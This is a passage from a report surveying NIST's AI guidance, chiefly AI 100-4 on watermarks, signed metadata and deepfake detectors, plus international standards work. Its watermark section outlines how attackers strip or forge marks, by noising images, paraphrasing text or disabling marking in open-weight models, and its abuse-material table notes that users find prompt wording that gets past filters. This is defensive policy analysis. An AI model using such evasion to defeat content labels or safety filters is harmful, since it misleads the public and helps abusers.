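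If NIST applied the instruction to AI 600-1, how much it would have to remove would depend on how it read the word "references". The section on environmental impacts discusses energy and carbon emissions without using the phrase "climate change". Checking whether a hiring tool makes more mistakes about one group of applicants is a test of accuracy, so NIST could keep it without endorsing any diversity policy. NIST would have more trouble keeping its advice to recruit demographically diverse red teams, or the passages on disinformation campaigns.

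NIST has not revised the profile, AI 600-1, so far. In August 2026 its catalog still listed Autio, Schwartz and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) with the original date of 26 July 2024. A revised AI RMF could still make the profile harder to use, because NIST arranged the profile's actions under the framework's numbered subcategories. Map 1.2, for example, calls for teams that reflect demographic diversity, and Measure 2.12 calls for assessing environmental impact. If NIST deletes or renumbers these subcategories, the matching actions in the profile will point to text that no longer exists.

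## What did NIST publish on synthetic content and international standards?

Many of the actions NIST lists for companies in AI 600-1 involve tracing where content came from, but the document doesn't explain how well the available techniques work. NIST covered that in AI 100-4, *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), which surveys ways to mark, trace and detect synthetic content. It released a draft on 29 April 2024 and the final version on 20 November. NIST says the final version reflects responses to the RFI.

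### What commenters wanted

The RFI drew responses from companies with a commercial interest in how the government would define a good label. NIST's list of respondents includes the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that writes a specification for signed metadata, and two of its members, Adobe and Truepic. Digimarc and IMATAG, which sell watermarks, also responded.

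Truepic and Digimarc also argued for their methods in the Senate. Mounir Ibrahim of Truepic described attaching a file's history to the file itself, secured with a digital signature, in a format that any compliant platform or device could read. Digimarc's chief executive, Riley McCormack, welcomed the order on the day Biden signed it but called standards for the labeling tools themselves critical (McCormack, 2023, *Statement from Digimarc CEO, Riley McCormack, on Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*). McCormack later told the Senate that people used the term "digital watermarking" inconsistently or wrongly, and McCormack looked to NIST for "fit-for-purpose" standards.

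Both companies would gain from a government standard that suited their products. The Computing Community Consortium, which represents computing researchers, was more doubtful. It told NIST that people can remove or forge metadata and watermarks, and that reliable detection did not yet exist.

WITNESS's *Request for Information Related to NIST's Assignments* (2024) is mainly about the people content labels could endanger. WITNESS, a human rights organization that helps people document abuses on video, wanted labels to show how content was made, but not who made it. It said that the software, model version and date would be enough for an AI-generated image. For ordinary photos and video, it wanted any record of edits to be optional, because someone who films an abuse may need to blur a face or stay anonymous. Otherwise, WITNESS warned, viewers might distrust a citizen journalist who left out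 credentials for safety, while trusting a state broadcaster that included them.

WITNESS's Deepfake Rapid Response Force, which analyzes suspected fakes for fact-checkers, had received nearly 30 cases. Many were crude edits or real footage presented in a false context, which a deepfake detector may not expose. Audio was harder to analyze, partly because developers had trained most detection models on English.

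In *Reducing the Risk of Synthetic Content*, the nonprofits Thorn and All Tech Is Human focused on preventing harmful images from being made. They told NIST about safeguards against AI-generated child sexual abuse material that they had been developing with leading AI companies since July 2023.

### Watermarks

A hidden watermark is a small, systematic change to content that a detector can recognize. In a simple image watermark, software changes the last binary digit of selected pixels. For example, a brightness of 200 becomes 201. Nobody can see the difference, but a program given the pixels' locations can read the altered digits as a message. Anyone can destroy this message by overwriting the same digits, and compressing or cropping the image may destroy it by accident. Stronger methods spread the pattern across the image or build it into the random noise from which many image generators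 start.

A common method of watermarking text influences which words the model chooses. Language models write one token (a word or part of one) at a time. Before each choice, the software uses the preceding text to split the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list, and makes the model favor green tokens. A detector that can reconstruct the lists then counts the green tokens.

If each list contains half the vocabulary, an unmarked text of 200 tokens should have about 100 green ones, and the chance of 140 or more is below one in ten million. An unmarked text of 25 tokens will have 17 or more green ones about one time in twenty. Both results are about 70% green, but only the longer text gives the detector strong evidence.

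Attackers can remove most existing watermarks. They can add noise to an image until the watermark disappears, then use an AI system to reconstruct a clean picture. Researchers have proved that this works against any watermark that changes the original pixels only slightly, but the proof doesn't cover methods that shape the image from the start. For text, attackers can use another model to paraphrase it. NIST cites research in which repeated paraphrasing cut the detection rate to 20% for texts of about 225 words. In other tests, paraphrasing did little to reduce detection in texts longer than about 400 words.

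Users of models with openly available weights can often switch off the software that adds the watermark. Even if developers have trained a model to mark its own output, a little further training may remove that behavior.

People can also forge a watermark, for example to make real evidence look AI-generated. In one set of experiments, detectors attributed 80% of forged texts to a model that had not written them. Keeping the detection method secret makes forgery harder, but then the public has to rely on whoever controls the detector.

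### Signed metadata

Metadata can hold much more information than a watermark can, including the tool, the time, the author and every later edit. Since anyone can alter ordinary metadata, C2PA's specification adds a digital signature. The software computes a hash, a short code derived from the file and its metadata, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if someone has changed the file or its metadata even slightly.

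A valid signature shows that the key holder vouched for the record and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the record is true. A camera may sign a picture that its built-in AI has retouched, and a thief who extracts the camera's key can sign anything. Metadata is also easy to lose. Social media platforms often delete it from uploaded files, sometimes to protect users' privacy.

Partnership on AI's *Comments to NIST Report on Reducing the Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024) asked NIST to give signed metadata its own section, and the final version of the report has one. But NIST also noted that the C2PA coalition had evaluated its specification mainly by studying the harms it might cause, and had run that study itself. NIST wanted outside analysis and tests of whether such systems deliver their promised benefits.

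### Detectors

A detector can work without cooperation from whoever made the content. It checks for traces of the generation process, such as mismatched shadows, unusual noise patterns or very predictable wording. Many detectors are AI models trained on labeled examples, and they work best on content from the generators whose output they were trained on.

People checking a suspicious image seldom know whether a generator made it, or which one. NIST cites a 2023 paper in which detectors were right 61% to 70% of the time on images from unfamiliar generators, and a 2022 paper in which the range was 50% to 62%. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time if half the images were fake. For audio, the results available in September 2024 ranged from 50% to well above 90%, depending on the method and the test.

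Deepfake-Eval-2024, a benchmark reported in March 2025, also found large drops in performance outside the laboratory. It tested open-source detectors on fakes that had circulated online in 2024. Their AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random genuine item, was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on older benchmarks. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts.

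Average accuracy can also hide the most damaging errors. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of human writing, a university that checks 10,000 human-written essays will get 100 false alarms. NIST notes that students have been wrongly accused of cheating because of such tools, and that detectors are more likely to misjudge English written by non-native speakers.

### An image that loses its metadata

Combining the techniques can make up for some of their weaknesses. Suppose someone uses an AI generator to make a picture of a flooded hospital. The generator attaches signed metadata recording the tool and the time, and hides a watermark in the pixels. The user posts the picture on a platform that deletes the metadata, and a viewer saves a copy.

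The copy no longer has a readable record of its origin, but a robust watermark has probably survived. If the watermark carries no information beyond its presence, a viewer with the right detector learns that the picture probably came from that company's generator, but not when it was made or whether anyone has edited it since.

A more capable watermark can also carry an identifier. Content Authenticity Initiative's *Durable Content Credentials* explains that a watermark has room for very little data, so it serves as a link to the full signed record, which the company has stored elsewhere. NSA (2025) guidance describes the same combination, with fingerprint matching as another way to find the record. The viewer can then check the signature and compare the picture with the record, since someone could have edited the picture or copied the watermark onto a different one.

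If the viewer finds no watermark either, they cannot tell whether the picture is real. A generated picture may show no mark because its generator doesn't add one, because someone removed it, or because the viewer used the wrong company's detector, and a genuine photograph may never have had one. NIST suggests that a missing mark could become informative in some contexts, but only if marking becomes widespread.

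NIST also cites research in which people trusted content less when its provenance information was marked as incomplete or falsified than when they saw no provenance information, even if the content was honest.

Companies have made some progress on finding the right detector. In its final text, NIST cites version 1.3 of C2PA's specification and notes that C2PA had not specified a watermarking scheme for identifiers. But Digimarc (2024) had announced in August that version 2.1 linked credentials to watermarks, so this part of NIST's account was already out of date when it was published. Adobe and Digimarc have also demonstrated a single browser extension that reads both companies' watermarks and retrieves the matching records, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Digital watermarking for interoperable and durable Content Credentials*.

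### Sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults

Labels are of limited use against sexual abuse because a fake image can humiliate a victim even if everyone knows it is fake. NIST therefore wrote a separate chapter on child sexual abuse material and on intimate images of real people made without their consent.

| Measure | How it works | A limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Developers remove abusive images before training | A model may still combine what it learned from lawful images |
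| Filtering prompts | Classifiers or lists of banned words block requests | Users can find wording that gets through |
| Filtering outputs | A classifier checks each image before releasing it | Some images are ambiguous, and consent is not visible |
| Matching known images | Platforms compare files with shared databases of hashes | It catches only images that someone has already identified |
| Provenance data | A mark shows that an AI tool made the image | Offenders can remove marks or use tools without them |
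| Red-teaming | Testers try to make the system produce such images | Producing child abuse material may be illegal even in a test |

These measures can fail. The creators of LAION-5B, a large collection of web images, tried to filter out sexual and harmful content, but investigators still found real child abuse material in it.

Matching has technical limits too. A cryptographic hash changes completely if someone alters a single pixel, so it misses edited copies. A perceptual hash stays similar after small changes, but it sometimes matches the wrong image. An AI model can even reconstruct the original image from some perceptual hashes, so a leaked database could expose victims again. NIST writes in the final text that matching "will prevent all harms" from such images, but it evidently left out the word "not", because the same sentence then describes a reduction in harm.

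NIST concluded that none of the techniques in AI 100-4 is a comprehensive solution and that people must combine them with social measures outside the report's scope. The evidence supports this, but the conclusion does little to help a company choose among the techniques. NIST set no minimum accuracy for detectors or minimum durability for watermarks.

The company commitments that Thorn had described to NIST became public in April 2024, and Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) gives a first annual update on them. In December 2025, Thorn (2025) announced a safety protocol, written with the UK AI Security Institute, that covers model training, deployment, hosting and moderation.

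### Changes and criticism between draft and final

NIST lists nearly 50 comments on the draft of AI 100-4. The Future of Privacy Forum (2024), a nonprofit, agreed with NIST that provenance had to be balanced against privacy, but said nobody had yet worked out how. A provenance record attached to a picture can reach people its maker never meant to share it with. It was also unclear how a right to delete personal data would apply to such records. The forum asked NIST to explore privacy-enhancing technologies, which let people use data while revealing less of it. It also asked NIST to consider virtual reality and other immersive settings, where impersonation may be more convincing.

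The final version only partly addressed these criticisms. NIST acknowledged that people have more control over their privacy if they can delete their metadata across systems, and it called for better modeling of privacy threats. It did not explain how deletion would work once many organizations held copies. The main text does not discuss immersive technology. NIST came closest to addressing privacy-enhancing technologies when it suggested studying privacy-preserving hashes for abusive images.

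NIST also narrowed the report's stated purpose. In the summary of the April draft, NIST listed "asserting ownership of content" as one use of these techniques and named copyright problems among the harms of synthetic content. It dropped both from the corresponding passages of the final version. The artists who had complained to NIST about training data could expect little from this document either.

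### The plan for international standards

NIST published AI 100-5, *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards*, on 26 July 2024, the same day as AI 600-1. Private bodies write most technical standards used in the United States, and companies supply many of the experts. NIST can contribute research and staff but can't order a standards body to adopt a text, so the plan focuses on where the government should direct its efforts.

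Commenters had disagreed about what most needed attention. The American Action Forum wanted NIST to draw on methods companies already used and to align its guidance with international and allied frameworks where beneficial. WITNESS was more concerned about who writes the standards. It argued that standards bodies treat their work as strictly technical and so undervalue the experience of the people a standard will affect.

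JD Supra's *The NIST Hops on the AI Bandwagon* (2024) reports that NIST's April draft sorted subjects by how ready they were for standardization. The most ready subjects included transparency about a system's characteristics and data between the organizations that build AI and those that use it. Many developers already publish such information, so a standards committee has existing practices to compare.

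NIST thought energy consumption also needed a standard, but that more scientific work had to come first. Two companies could report very different figures for the same model if one counted only the final training run and the other included failed attempts. Interpretability, the study of how a model reaches its results, also needed significant foundational work. Without a way to tell correct explanations from merely plausible ones, a standard could give official approval to false explanations.

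NIST listed data sets for testing and evaluation, along with energy consumption, among the subjects that needed more science before standardization. This caution was in line with Data & Society's warning about endorsing tests that do not measure what they should.

### What followed

In January 2025, NSA's *Content Credentials* referred readers to AI 100-4 for a fuller survey of provenance techniques. NIST had also begun testing detectors. Its GenAI program, announced in April 2024, has one track for systems that generate content and another for systems that try to identify it, according to Biometric Update's *NIST data protection guidance, international standards follow Biden executive order*.

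The AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed using this kind of work more narrowly, to help the legal system deal with fake evidence. It recommended that NIST consider turning Guardians of Forensic Evidence, its program for evaluating deepfake detection, into a formal guideline with a voluntary benchmark. Since the same plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation from the AI RMF, the administration seems to have objected to one use of the research and not to the techniques. Courts may also be a more suitable setting for detectors, since NIST had suggested in AI 100-4 that analysts might make better use of them than the general public.

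In March 2025, NIST started a "zero drafts" project for AI standards. NIST collects public input, writes a preliminary text and submits it to a standards body for further development. This lets people outside the standards committee influence the first draft, though the committee may still rewrite it without them. During 2025, NIST published outlines for standards on testing AI systems and on documenting models and data sets. Documentation is part of transparency, which NIST had ranked in 2024 among the subjects most ready for standards.

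In February 2026, CAISI launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative for AI systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. It supports industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on agents' security and identity. NIST had separately asked for information on securing agents, and Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) counts more than 80 substantive replies. They mainly recommended that NIST extend existing frameworks rather than build a new regime. SIIA (2024) had given similar advice in response to the December 2023 RFI, recommending that NIST base its generative AI companion on existing standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how organizations manage AI.

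AI agents will also complicate content labeling. NIST warned in AI 100-4 that as people use agents for more tasks, the line between synthetic and other content will blur, and the current definitions may stop being useful.
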